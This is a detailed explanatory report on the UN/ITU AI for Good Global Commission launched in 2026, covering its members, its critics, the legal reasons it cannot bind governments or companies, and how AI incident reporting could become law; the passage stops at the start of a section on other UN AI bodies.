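# The UN's AI for Good Global Commission and its lack of binding authority

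## What is the AI for Good Global Commission?

The AI for Good Global Commission is a group of heads of state, ministers, company executives and leaders of international organisations who meet to discuss how to make AI more trustworthy, more widely available and more useful. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, launched it on 2 July 2026. The commission can bring people together, study questions and issue calls to action, but it cannot make rules that governments or companies must obey.

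The ITU dates from 1865, long before the UN. It has 194 member states, along with more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. According to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), it mainly coordinates the world's use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, sets technical standards and extends communications networks to people who lack them.

The ITU held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in 2017, in the belief that AI could help with hunger, disease and a warming planet if people deployed it responsibly, according to Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin's keynote to the 2026 summit. In *Together for AI for Good* (2026), she also put the community around the summit at more than 60,000 members. The event is part conference and part technology fair, with policy sessions and demonstrations of robots and brain-computer interfaces.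 The ITU organises it with more than 50 UN partners and the Swiss government, according to its *From principles to practice* (2026). The commission takes its name from the summit and meets there.

### Four legal terms

A binding rule is one that states or companies must follow by law, even if no one enforces it. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to report harmful leaks of personal data to a regulator, generally within 72 hours.

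A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law on those that join. For example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires member states to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Because treaties bind governments first, a company is normally affected only once its own government has written the treaty's terms into national law.

Soft law means principles, recommendations and voluntary commitments that guide conduct without creating a legal duty. For example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 that governments can ignore without breaking any law.

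A recommendation is a kind of soft law in which an international body formally advises its members in writing what to do. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted one on the ethics of AI in 2021. The ITU uses the word more narrowly for technical standards, such as the one that sets the format of international telephone numbers. Following an ITU Recommendation is voluntary unless a national law or a contract makes it compulsory.

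The commission's calls to action are also soft law, and a fairly weak form of it, because they come from the commissioners alone, without the vote of member states that UNESCO's recommendation went through.

### Leadership, methods and focus areas

The commission's co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the American software company Salesforce. Bogdan-Martin is "Permanent Vice-Chair", and the ITU provides the secretariat, according to the commission's *Strategic Overview*, a short founding document from 2026. Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'* reports that Kagame and Benioff will instead serve an initial term, but does not give its length. Bogdan-Martin won a second term as head of the ITU in November 2026, so the leadership has not changed since the launch.

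The AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* page lists "convene", "examine" and "advocate" as its three working methods. Convening means bringing together leaders from government, business and international institutions, which the commission does once a year at the summit. Examining means studying how people, data, software and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) work together. Advocating means issuing calls to action, which the page defines as "concise statements of shared priorities coupled with concrete initiatives". The Office of the President of Iceland's *No one country or actor can govern artificial intelligence* (2026) adds policy recommendations to the commission's tasks, but these would also be advice. None of the three methods involves writing rules, inspecting companies or imposing penalties.

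The same page names three focus areas:

- AI Trust concerns public confidence in AI. Here the commission will examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible development, while leaving room for innovation.
- AI Access concerns infrastructure and skills, with particular attention to developing countries.
- AI Impact concerns the use of AI on global problems. The commission wants to identify the problems that suit AI best and to secure commitments from governments and companies to work on them.

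The focus area on trust comes closest to regulation, since "intervention" could well include laws. But the commission has set out only to examine how much intervention is appropriate, leaving any intervention to others. Of the three focus areas, only the one on impact mentions commitments, and these would be to speed up the use of AI, not to limit it.

The *Strategic Overview* has a longer list of subjects, some of them more probing. It includes the limitations of large language models, the shortage of reliable data in many languages, the readiness of workforces, and how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development. It also includes how societies should respond when AI causes harm, and how heavy reliance on generative AI affects young people's judgment and learning. The commission intends to draw on earlier experience, such as governments' attempts to manage social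 media platforms. These are many subjects for a group with one scheduled meeting a year, and the ITU's staff would presumably do much of the study.

The AI for Good Global Commission is modeled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010 to promote internet access. Kagame has co-chaired the Broadband Commission from the start. The AI commission describes its work as a complement to two other UN initiatives, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

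### Who the members are

The launch announcement, Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026), gives the number of founding members as "more than 40" but lists 44. Paul Kagame's website and the Icelandic president's office also give 44, so this report uses that figure. The list breaks down by type as follows.

| Type of member | Number | Who they are |
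|---|---|---|
| Heads of state | 3 | The presidents of Rwanda, Estonia and Iceland |
| Government ministers | 5 | From Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo |
| Regional official | 1 | The African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy |
| Company executives and investors | 27 | See below |
| Heads of UN agencies | 4 | The ITU, UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and the World Intellectual Property Organization |
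| Head of another international organisation | 1 | The World Trade Organization |
| Non-profits and an industry association | 3 | The B Team, the Human Technology Foundation and the GSMA, which represents mobile network operators |

Business holds 27 of the 44 seats, about 61%, and national governments hold eight. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), which appeared the day before the launch, mentioned a policymaker from Saudi Arabia, but the published list has no Saudi member.

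The main AI developers represented on the commission are Amazon (chief executive Andy Jassy), Anthropic (co-founder Jack Clark), Cohere (co-founder and chief executive Aidan Gomez), Google (James Manyika, a president for research and society), Microsoft (president Brad Smith) and Sakana AI (co-founder Ren Ito). Two chipmakers, Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and Qualcomm (Cristiano Amon), also have seats. Most of the other executives come from companies that use AI or carry its traffic. They include the heads of the telephone operators MTN, Orange and Vodafone, the drug company Pfizer, the steelmaker ArcelorMittal and the cheese producer Bel. The musician will.i.am is a member as the founder of an AI company.

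OpenAI, Meta and the leading Chinese model developers are not on the commission, although the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE is. No member represents the government of the United States or China. Of the eight AI developers and chipmakers on the commission, six have their headquarters in the United States, Cohere in Canada and Sakana AI in Japan, and none of those three countries has a government member. The governments represented on the commission therefore cannot legislate in the home country of any of these eight companies, though they could still regulate what the companies sell within their own countries.

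Civil society also has little representation on the AI for Good Global Commission. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026) describes an open letter of 9 July in which more than 45 organisations and experts raised this with the ITU. On 30 June the Commission named civil society among the groups it would convene, but by August those words were no longer on its website.

### The first meeting and what has followed

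The ITU and the two co-chairs announced the commission on 2 July. On 8 July they held a public launch session at the summit in Geneva, followed by the first meeting. Some reports date the launch to 8 July instead of 2 July.

The members who spoke that week mostly wanted cooperation and practical help. Kagame argued that neither governments nor companies could deliver the benefits of AI alone, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports, and that the commission's success would depend on how it carried out its plans. In remarks on his website, he said the aim was to ensure that "everything we agree to do gets translated into tangible and practical outcomes". Benioff had told Axios beforehand that the first meeting would look for areas where the group was especially well placed to act. He named AI infrastructure, the use of AI in health, education, food security and disaster response, and trust and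 safety.

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, was more specific. In *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Response*, Teo (2026) asked the commission to help countries share their experience of using AI well, to offer guidance on keeping some choice over AI suppliers and terms, and to help work out how to make the use of AI last beyond individual projects. A body with no legal power could help with all of this. A small country negotiating with a large AI supplier may get more from knowing what terms other countries obtained than from a declaration of principles. Trust and safety is the only item on Benioff's list where voluntary cooperation could fall short, because a company may have a commercial reason not to cooperate.

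According to the ITU's account of the week, the commissioners used their first meeting to call for urgent action on trust, equitable access and real-world AI solutions. The account mentions no document, target, deadline or funding. The three themes nearly match the commission's three focus areas, which were on its website by 30 June, more than a week before the meeting. The commission defines a call to action as shared priorities paired with concrete initiatives, but the ITU's account contains only the priorities. It would be harsh to conclude much from this, since a first meeting of 44 people with other jobs was never likely to produce a detailed programme.

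On 9 July, the same week as the commission's meeting, the ITU (2026) set up a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents. The group will develop ways to check who or what an agent is and whether its behaviour remains trustworthy. It is part of the ITU's standards work rather than the commission's, and the agency's summary of the week covers it separately from the commission's meeting.

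Little seems to have happened since. According to the commission's website in August, new commissioners were "set to join", but the site named none and displayed no report or call to action. No report, call to action, working group or new member came to light between then and early December 2026, though some of the commission's work may be going on out of public view. The next regular meeting is due at the 2027 summit.

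Huang, a founding member, joined as Nvidia's chief executive but had to resign from that job in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia establishes committee to oversee national security after abrupt departure* (2026). It is unclear whether he keeps his seat. The July list gives each member's name and office, and neither the *Strategic Overview* nor the "About" page explains whether a seat belongs to the person or to the organisation.

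## What did critics say about it in July 2026?

Some commentators pointed out that the AI for Good Global Commission has no power to regulate anyone, which the commission never denied. Others doubted that it could achieve its own aims, either because they expected its members to struggle to agree on anything concrete or because they thought the ITU had left out people the commission needed. The founders have a good answer to the complaint about power, but they have said much less about the membership.

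### The lack of power to make rules

The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) was the most direct about the commission's lack of power. His article for Tech Policy Press on 10 July, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, called its mandate "deliberately practical rather than regulatory" and noted that it cannot make rules. He also asked what the UN can do about AI while Washington, Brussels and Beijing pursue competing ideas of how to govern it. He saw the commission, a "leaders' club", as one half of the UN's answer and technical standards as the other.

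The commission's documents support his point. In its *Strategic Overview*, the AI for Good Global Commission says it will explore, consider and inform, and it claims no authority over governments or companies. However, its stated purpose is "not simply to advance dialogue" but to help find practical ways forward, so it would fall short by its own standard if it produced only talk.

The founders present the commission as a way for people who build AI and people who make policy to act together. Benioff told Axios that it would include those who "build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities". In Salesforce's launch announcement, Bogdan-Martin argued that no single organisation could make AI serve everyone, and that the work would take "collective leadership" and expertise from several sectors.

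This is a reasonable case for a body without legal power. Governments can legislate on advanced AI, but companies have most of the technical knowledge about it. A health minister drafting rules for AI in hospitals needs to hear from developers and users where the systems fail. Executives may also speak more openly to a body that can't fine them. But they could also use the meetings to talk ministers out of rules that would cost them money, which is one reason it matters who else attends.

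Some people understandably wanted more from the commission. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for global AI regulation at the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the organisation that manages Germany's .de internet addresses, quotes him as saying that "those who build it must be accountable". The commission opened in Geneva on 8 July. Its members included many of the people who build AI, but it had no means of holding them to account.

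Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, explained this gap by telling a panel on AI oversight that truly binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate, as Stokel-Walker paraphrases him. In his view, that leaves "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that reach users wherever they live.

Both of these already happen, so small countries live with rules that others wrote. A company that changes its product to comply with a large market's law often sells the changed version everywhere, because maintaining one version is cheaper than maintaining several. When an AI developer decides what its chatbot will refuse to do, that decision usually applies in Togo as well as in California.

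If Lamanauskas is right that a global regulator is not a realistic option, the commission should instead be compared with a world in which Namibia's minister has no regular meeting with senior people from Google and Microsoft. Such a meeting has some value, although it gives her no vote on what the companies do. Lamanauskas helped to lead the agency that runs the commission, so he has an interest in the view that binding rules are impossible, which makes a voluntary body look better. But Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards, was pessimistic too. According to Stokel-Walker, she thought getting a treaty before the 2027 Global Dialogue would be "difficult".

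Stokel-Walker did think the commission could make it harder for companies and states to go their own way and set standards for the whole world. He did not explain how, but pressure from customers is one plausible way. Many of the companies on the commission buy AI from others. If Pfizer, FedEx and Vodafone all asked for the same safety tests before signing a contract, developers would have a commercial reason to run them, including OpenAI and Meta, which have no seats on the commission. The commission could organise this without legal power, but it has not proposed anything like it.

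Pressure on states is harder to imagine. The United States and China are the countries most able to act independently on AI, and neither government has a member on the commission.

### The difficulty of agreeing on concrete goals

The day before the launch, Axios predicted that the group would struggle to reach "cohesive, concrete goals" that rose above politics and calls for digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own data, computing and technology suppliers. It also expected "responsible AI solutions" to be well received in Geneva but harder to carry out within individual companies or across countries with diverging AI laws.

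This criticism holds the commission to its own standard, since a call to action is supposed to include concrete initiatives. The members' conflicting interests make that difficult. Singapore's minister asked the commission for guidance on keeping some choice over AI suppliers, and several of the largest suppliers are fellow members. A cloud computing company has less reason to endorse advice that would help its customers move to a competitor than to endorse "trust" and "access". The commission does not appear to have published a rule for adopting its calls to action, so it is unclear whether a few unhappy members could block or weaken one.

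No concrete initiative had become public by early December, which fits the prediction so far. But five months is a short time for a body that meets once a year, so the 2027 summit will be a fairer test.

Axios said the commission might be most successful at bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people who, by the ITU's estimate, lack internet access. That seems right, because hardly any member stands to lose from it. Telephone operators would gain customers, chipmakers would sell more equipment and governments would get investment.

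Stokel-Walker was less hopeful even about access. He used the Broadband Commission, the AI commission's model, to illustrate what voluntary initiatives cannot do, since a quarter of the world's population is still offline after 15 years of its advocacy. But that figure does not show how many people would be offline without the Broadband Commission. Legal power also would not have removed the main obstacle in many places, which is the cost of building networks for people who can pay little.

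There is also some evidence against the critics' view. During the same week in July, the ITU announced that its Partner2Connect coalition, which collects voluntary pledges from governments, companies and others to expand internet access, had passed its $100 billion target. But those pledges still have to be turned into working connections, and people need more than a connection to use AI well.

The commission's role among the UN's other AI initiatives is also vague, which makes concrete work harder. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a retired professor of internet policy who writes the DENIC newsletter, found its relationship to the Scientific Panel unclear. The panel's first report, published on 1 July, covers subjects including health, education, economic effects and the protection of children, and the commission plans to work on similar ones. It would make sense for the panel to assess the evidence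 and the commission to find companies and governments willing to act on it. The commission has said only that its work will "complement" the panel's, without committing to this division.

### Who is missing from the commission

Unlike a regulator, which can make a company follow a rule it dislikes and had no part in writing, the commission has to persuade. It therefore depends heavily on who its members are and whether outsiders trust them, which makes the criticisms of its membership more serious than the complaint that it cannot regulate.

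The fullest criticism is the *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which 37 organisations and 11 individuals signed. The signatories include the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy in Britain, the Committee to Protect Journalists, and digital rights groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America. They welcome the commission, praise the ITU's record and do not ask for the commission to have any power to regulate.

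The signatories find the commission's membership "difficult to reconcile" with the multistakeholder model, under which civil society, academics and technical experts should help to manage the internet alongside governments and companies. The World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in two stages in 2003 and 2005, helped to establish that model, and the ITU has helped to carry it forward for more than two decades.

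The signatories also argue that civil society groups and academics often know how AI affects privacy, working conditions, children and free expression, because they work with the people affected or study them. They complain that international bodies too often ask these groups to comment only after setting priorities. They contrast this with the Global Dialogue, and thank its co-chairs for including civil society and academia.

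The letter makes four requests of the ITU:

- to give independent civil society groups and academics a meaningful part in the commission itself
- to set up a regular procedure through which civil society can inform its work
- to explain how the commission relates to the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and other UN initiatives
- to meet the signatories in Geneva that week, if schedules allowed

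The published list of members largely supports the complaint. No commissioner comes from a university, a trade union, a consumer group or a human rights organisation. Stokel-Walker and Kleinwächter both went slightly too far in writing that civil society was missing altogether, since two commissioners lead non-profits. Jesper Brodin chairs The B Team, a group of business leaders who campaign for more responsible companies, and Father Eric Salobir, a Catholic priest, heads the Human Technology Foundation. The letter's phrase, "limited presence", is more accurate.

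The complaint about timing is also justified, because the commission had chosen its three focus areas by 30 June, before its members had met. But it says it will "continue to revisit its priorities" as AI develops, so people who join later could still change them.

A defender of the commission could reply that presidents and ministers already represent the public, and Benioff's phrase about people who "represent communities" may refer to them. Sonia Livingstone, a London School of Economics professor who works on child safety and signed the letter, accepted that governments were probably doing their best. But according to Stokel-Walker, she said organisations working with marginalised or vulnerable people are the "quickest to hear the voices of those who are affected" by AI.

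Livingstone's objection is directly relevant to the commission's programme, which includes AI's effects on young people. The 5Rights Foundation, one of the signatories, works on this subject. A charity that helps children may hear of a new kind of harm months before it appears in official statistics. The commission could study the subject without such groups, using published research, but it would probably learn of problems later.

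The commission also has no members from Latin American governments or companies. In the launch announcement, the founders promised to ensure "the participation of developing countries", and they have a good claim to have done so for Africa, where four governments and the African Union have members. The letter's signatories, who asked for seats, include InternetLab and Data Privacy Brasil from Brazil, Fundación Karisma from Colombia, Hiperderecho from Peru and Derechos Digitales from Chile, so they could have helped to fill the Latin American gap.

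Giulio Coppi, who works on humanitarian issues at the digital rights organisation Access Now, made a broader complaint about the whole summit. He told Stokel-Walker that while the Global Dialogue had "sounded the alarm bells" about the humanitarian risks of AI, the AI for Good summit had spent the week listening to what industry meant by "good". Access Now was planning a rival event for the following week, called "Not AI for Good". Coppi's account is a campaigner's summary of an event with thousands of participants and many sessions. It fits the commission better, since business holds 27 of the 44 seats and will have a large say in which uses of AI the commission promotes.

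The absence of the American and Chinese governments is a different problem. Civil society groups could tell the commission more about the effects of AI, but those two governments could act on its conclusions, and most of the leading developers are based in their countries. Stokel-Walker noted that American companies were nevertheless heavily represented. Their executives can make promises about their own products but cannot commit the US government to anything.

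It is unclear whether the ITU invited either government. The US might have declined an invitation, since according to DENIC it rejects even the Global Dialogue. The ITU could fairly say that if it had waited for both powers, there would be no commission. That would excuse their absence, but it would not make the commission's advice more likely to reach them.

### The website change and the ITU's response

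On 30 June, the AI for Good Global Commission's "About" page described its members as leaders from "government, business, civil society, and international institutions". On 19 August, the page had the same sentence without "civil society". Both versions call the commission "multistakeholder", a term the letter's signatories reserve for bodies in which civil society and academics take a meaningful part.

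The dates do not establish whether the deletion was a response to the open letter, because the ITU could have made it at any time in those seven weeks, including before the letter. The launch announcement of 2 July already spoke of leaders from "government, business and international organizations", with no mention of civil society. Someone may have brought the website into line with the announcement, or with the actual list of members. The ITU's later wording is more accurate, but the signatories wanted the membership itself changed to fit the earlier description.

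More encouragingly, a sentence added to the commission's home page by 11 August says that new commissioners will join and broaden the range of "expertise and stakeholder perspectives". The ITU may intend to appoint people from civil society or universities, but the sentence could equally mean more executives and ministers.

By early December, no public reply from the ITU to the letter had come to light. The closest thing to an answer is a press release from 8 July, the day before ECNL publicised the letter. In it, the ITU stressed that civil society helps to shape the programme of the WSIS Forum, a yearly conference held alongside the AI for Good summit. Shaping that programme is real participation, but it gives civil society no say in what the commission studies or recommends.

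The ITU could meet most of the letter's requests without changing the commission's legal position. It could grant the request for seats with a few appointments, and explain in a page how the commission fits with the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. A regular procedure for outside advice would take more work, because the commissioners meet only once a year and the ITU's staff would have to collect the advice and pass it to them between meetings.

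## Why can it not make binding rules?

The AI for Good Global Commission cannot make binding rules because no government has agreed to obey it. International bodies get legal power from treaties, in which states agree in advance to be bound by certain decisions. No treaty gives the commission this power. The ITU, which runs the commission, has no power over AI developers to pass on to it.

### Where binding power comes from in the UN

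A state does not normally have to follow an international rule that it never accepted. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main agreement on how treaties work, requires states to carry out the treaties they have joined (Article 26). It also says that a treaty creates no duties for a state outside it without that state's consent (Article 34). Custom can also bind states if they consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, but no such custom has formed for reporting or testing AI.

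The UN's founding treaty, the Charter of 1945, gives the General Assembly little power to bind the UN's 193 members, who have one vote each. Article 10 lets the Assembly discuss any subject within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it. Articles 11, 13 and 14 give it similar powers over peace and security, international cooperation, the development of international law, and the peaceful settlement of tense situations. Under Article 12, it may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is handling unless the Council asks. Because these articles let the Assembly recommend but not command, a resolution on AI does not oblige any member to change its laws, even if every member votes for it.

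The main exceptions concern the UN's own affairs. For example, under Article 17 the Assembly approves the budget and decides how much each member must pay.

The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty, which states then decide whether to join. In December 2024, it adopted a convention against cybercrime, which takes effect only after 40 states have joined, and only for the states that join.

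The Security Council, which has 15 member states, is much more powerful. In Article 25 of the Charter, UN members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Under Chapter VII, it can order economic sanctions or authorise military force once it has found a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Such a decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. In a resolution, "decides" usually signals a legal duty and "calls upon" a request.

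The UN Secretary-General has no power to legislate, so Guterres's call for global AI regulation in July 2026 did not oblige anyone to regulate.

### What the ITU can require of its members

The ITU works with the UN by agreement but has its own members, budget and treaty, the ITU Constitution. Its powers come from that treaty, not from the UN Charter.

Article 4 of the Constitution lists the ITU's legal instruments. They are the Constitution itself, a companion treaty called the Convention, and two sets of Administrative Regulations, which are "binding on all Member States". The list does not include ITU Recommendations or the resolutions that governments pass at the plenipotentiary conference, where they meet every four years to set the ITU's policy and elect its leaders.

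| Text | What it covers | Does it bind member states? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and Convention | The ITU's purposes, structure and working methods | Yes |
| Radio Regulations | Radio frequencies and satellite orbits | Yes |
| International Telecommunication Regulations | Telecommunications services between countries | Yes |
| Plenipotentiary resolutions | The ITU's priorities and programmes | No, though they direct the ITU's own work |
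| ITU Recommendations | Technical standards | No |
| Opinions of the ITU's policy forum | Shared views on digital policy | No |
| The commission's calls to action | AI | No |

The two sets of regulations apply to companies through governments. Under Article 6, member states must impose the rules on the telecommunications operators they authorise, if those operators provide international services or could interfere with another country's radio services. Governments usually do this through licences and national law.

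States have a strong reason to follow the Radio Regulations, because radio signals cross borders and a country that ignored the rules would invite interference with its own broadcasts and satellites. But even binding ITU rules depend on governments to enforce them. Iran complained to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, was operating there without permission. The board sided with Iran in 2023. It asked the United States and Norway, the two governments responsible for the network, to stop the service, but people in Iran went on using it.

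The International Telecommunication Regulations are closer to the internet and AI, but not very close. Digital Watch's *International Telecommunication Union* describes their overall aim as helping telecommunications networks connect and work together worldwide. A rule about how a company tests a language model would be a large departure from that aim.

### The 2012 conference in Dubai

ITU members split when they tried to extend the International Telecommunication Regulations to newer technology. The regulations dated from 1988, before most people had heard of the internet, and governments met in Dubai in December 2012 to update them. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted governments to have a larger role in running the internet. The United States and many European countries wanted to keep the internet out of the regulations.

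The final text was a compromise. It left out the most ambitious proposals and excluded the content of communications from its scope, but it added articles on network security and spam that asked states only to "endeavour" to act. A separate, non-binding resolution on the internet accompanied it. Despite the mild wording, many opponents feared that some governments might use the spam article to justify censorship, because a government can't filter spam without some way of examining messages.

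Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did, including China, Russia and Brazil. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and India, although some of the 55 wanted to consult their governments first rather than refusing outright. The new version took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted it, while the 1988 version still applies to the others.

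Under Article 54 of the ITU's Constitution, a revision enters into force only for states that consent to it, although it can apply provisionally to states that have signed. So the 89 signatories could not impose even a mildly worded article about spam on the other 55.

Rules on AI might not divide governments in the same way. A duty to report accidents, for example, gives a government less opportunity to censor than a rule about spam. But members still disagree about whether to reopen the regulations. Before the plenipotentiary conference in Doha in November 2026, a group of African countries proposed changes to the process for reviewing the regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Some governments wanted new treaty negotiations and others wanted to end the review.

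The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposed another treaty conference because it could revive the "divisive 2012 split outcome". The numbers from Dubai support this warning, although the Internet Society has an interest in keeping the ITU out of internet standards. It is a non-profit that supports the existing standards system, in which engineers and companies have a large role.

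It is unclear how the governments in Doha settled the matter. The ITU's closing announcement does not explain it, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, and only authorised users can read the provisional Final Acts, which contain the conference's formal decisions.

### Who created the commission?

The AI for Good Global Commission seems to have begun as an initiative of Bogdan-Martin and the two co-chairs, without a decision by ITU member states. IT-Online's launch coverage reported that Kagame, Benioff and Bogdan-Martin launched it. Its *Strategic Overview* cites no resolution or other decision by governments as the commission's basis.

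Two ITU bodies could most naturally have created it. One is the plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's supreme body. The other is the ITU Council, a group of 48 member states that governs the organisation between those conferences. Their published work on AI shows no such decision:

- The 2022 plenipotentiary conference in Bucharest adopted Resolution 214 on AI. The ITU (2025) names this resolution as the guide for its AI programme, but governments adopted it almost four years before the commission's launch.
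- In 2025, the Secretary-General sent the Council a report on the ITU's AI activities, and asked it only to note the document, as ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) records. To note a report is to acknowledge it without approving or rejecting its contents.
- In March 2026, she sent a new report and made the same request. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) draws on a review of more than 100 AI activities and goes into such detail that it includes school clubs and a robotics contest for young people. It has no mention of the commission, which was then three months from its launch.
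- At its session in April and May 2026, the Council noted that report. The ITU (2026) adds that the Council put some of the previous year's savings towards short-term staff for AI for Good and other initiatives, again with no mention of the commission.
- At the 2026 plenipotentiary conference, 179 member states agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards, and help developing countries to build skills, according to Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*. Her summary includes neither the commission nor any binding rule for AI developers.

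These documents do not rule out that member states had a part in creating the commission. One of the 139 entries in the ITU's register of papers for the 2026 Council (ITU, 2026) could deal with the commission, as could the Doha Final Acts. But if 48 governments had approved it, there would have been good reason to say so in its founding document.

Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's Secretary-General, probably didn't need member states' approval to create the commission. Article 11 of the ITU's Constitution makes the Secretary-General responsible for coordinating the organisation's activities, and Article 1 lists partnership between member states and outside organisations among the ITU's purposes. Agency heads also initiated the Broadband Commission. By contrast, the UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue through a resolution of all its members.

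A vote of the Council would not have given the commission power to make binding rules, because the Council has no power over AI developers that it could delegate. The Scientific Panel has the General Assembly's backing and cannot bind anyone either. The commission's origin does affect its standing and how long it will last. A future Secretary-General could presumably close it without asking governments, and a government that dislikes its advice can point out that it never agreed to create the commission.

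### How a call to report incidents could become law

If the commission called on AI developers to report serious incidents, such as a model helping an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, developers could start reporting the next day and stop whenever they liked. Only governments could make reporting a legal duty, and they would have four main ways to do it.

The first is a treaty. Governments would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, who receives the reports and how much stays confidential. Each government would then sign the text and get whatever approval its constitution requires, which in the United States usually means approval by two-thirds of the senators voting. Each country would also need a law requiring companies to report, unless it already had one.

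Governments can agree on accident treaties quickly. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, they negotiated a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents and opened it for signature that September. But that convention requires governments to notify one another, and they already ran or licensed the reactors. Most governments know far less about what happens inside an AI company, so an AI treaty would also need a way to get information from developers.

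Governments could instead revise the ITU's regulations, but these are poorly suited to governing AI. Article 6 covers companies that run telecommunications, such as MTN, Orange and Vodafone, whose chief executives sit on the commission. It probably doesn't cover a company that offers a chatbot over other companies' networks. Google might be covered for its undersea cables, but is unlikely to be covered for its AI models.

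ITU members would therefore need a new world conference to extend the regulations to AI, and would probably have to amend the Constitution as well. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the delegations with voting rights at a plenipotentiary conference. The next regular one is due in 2030, although two-thirds of member states could request an extraordinary one sooner. Even then, the new rules would bind only the states that accepted them. After Dubai, governments seem to have little reason to choose this route.

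The Security Council could act much faster, since a single resolution could oblige all 193 UN members to make their companies report. It has issued such broad instructions before. Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Resolution 1540 of 2004 required states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

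A Security Council resolution on AI would need votes from nine members and would normally rest on a finding that AI incidents threaten international peace. That finding might be plausible after an AI-assisted attack on several countries' power grids, but it would be hard to justify for most accidents. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, could each veto it. Governments would still need national laws to apply the resolution to companies, as they did with the two earlier resolutions.

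National law is the most direct way to make companies report incidents, because a parliament can act without waiting for other countries. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The EU's AI Act, which applies in member states much like national law, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

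The eight national governments on the commission could seek similar laws for companies that sell AI in their countries, although Estonia, as an EU member, already applies the AI Act. A developer might leave a small market to avoid an unusual rule, so these countries would do better to use the same incident definition and reporting form. The commission could draft both, and although its draft would not be binding, the eight parliaments could copy it into law. Governments could also require reports in their contracts when they buy AI, which in many countries would need no new law.

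### What a president or chief executive can promise

Three heads of state sit on the commission, and international law gives them unusual powers. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they can sign a treaty without producing a document to prove their authority. They can sometimes bind their country by making a public statement. In 1974, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held France to statements by its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

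But the court looked for a clear intention to accept a legal duty, and it favoured a narrow reading of statements that limit a state's freedom. If Kagame endorsed a call for incident reporting, he would be supporting a "shared priority" alongside business executives and heads of charities, which would be very weak evidence that he intended to bind Rwanda. The call would not be a treaty either, because states and international organisations make treaties with one another, and most commissioners represent neither.

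Kagame's endorsement would not change Rwandan law, so a court in Kigali could not fine a developer for ignoring it. He could ask his government to propose a law, and he has more influence over the result than most presidents. The presidents of Estonia and Iceland hold largely ceremonial offices and would have to persuade their governments. Namibia's minister could propose a bill, but parliament would have to pass it.

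Chief executives can usually sign contracts for their companies, but a call to action is not a contract, because the company receives nothing in return and no one could sue if it stopped reporting incidents. A board could overrule the chief executive, and a successor could abandon the promise. If Huang had endorsed incident reporting in July, Nvidia would have been free to drop it after he resigned in November. Several of the AI developers' representatives, including those from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, are not chief executives.

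A public promise can still have some legal effect. If a company advertises that it reports every serious incident and then hides one, a consumer regulator may treat the claim as deceptive. The US Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy promises. The duty in such cases comes from consumer law and the company's own claim, so a company could avoid it by promising nothing.

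Under the Broadband Commission's *General Terms of Reference for Working Groups* (2021), commissioners join working groups voluntarily, can leave at any time by giving written notice, and take on no financial commitment unless they choose to. If the AI commission adopted similar terms, a developer that disliked a proposal on incident reporting could leave the group drafting it.

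## How does it fit among the UN's other AI bodies?

When the AI for Good Global Commission launched in July 2026, the UN already had a panel of scientists to assess the evidence on AI, a yearly forum where governments discuss it, an office to coordinate the UN's own work, and two sets of principles that governments had agreed on. None of these can bind AI developers either. The commission is unusual because business holds most of its seats. It has yet to explain how it will share the work with the other bodies.

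### The UN's AI bodies and agreements

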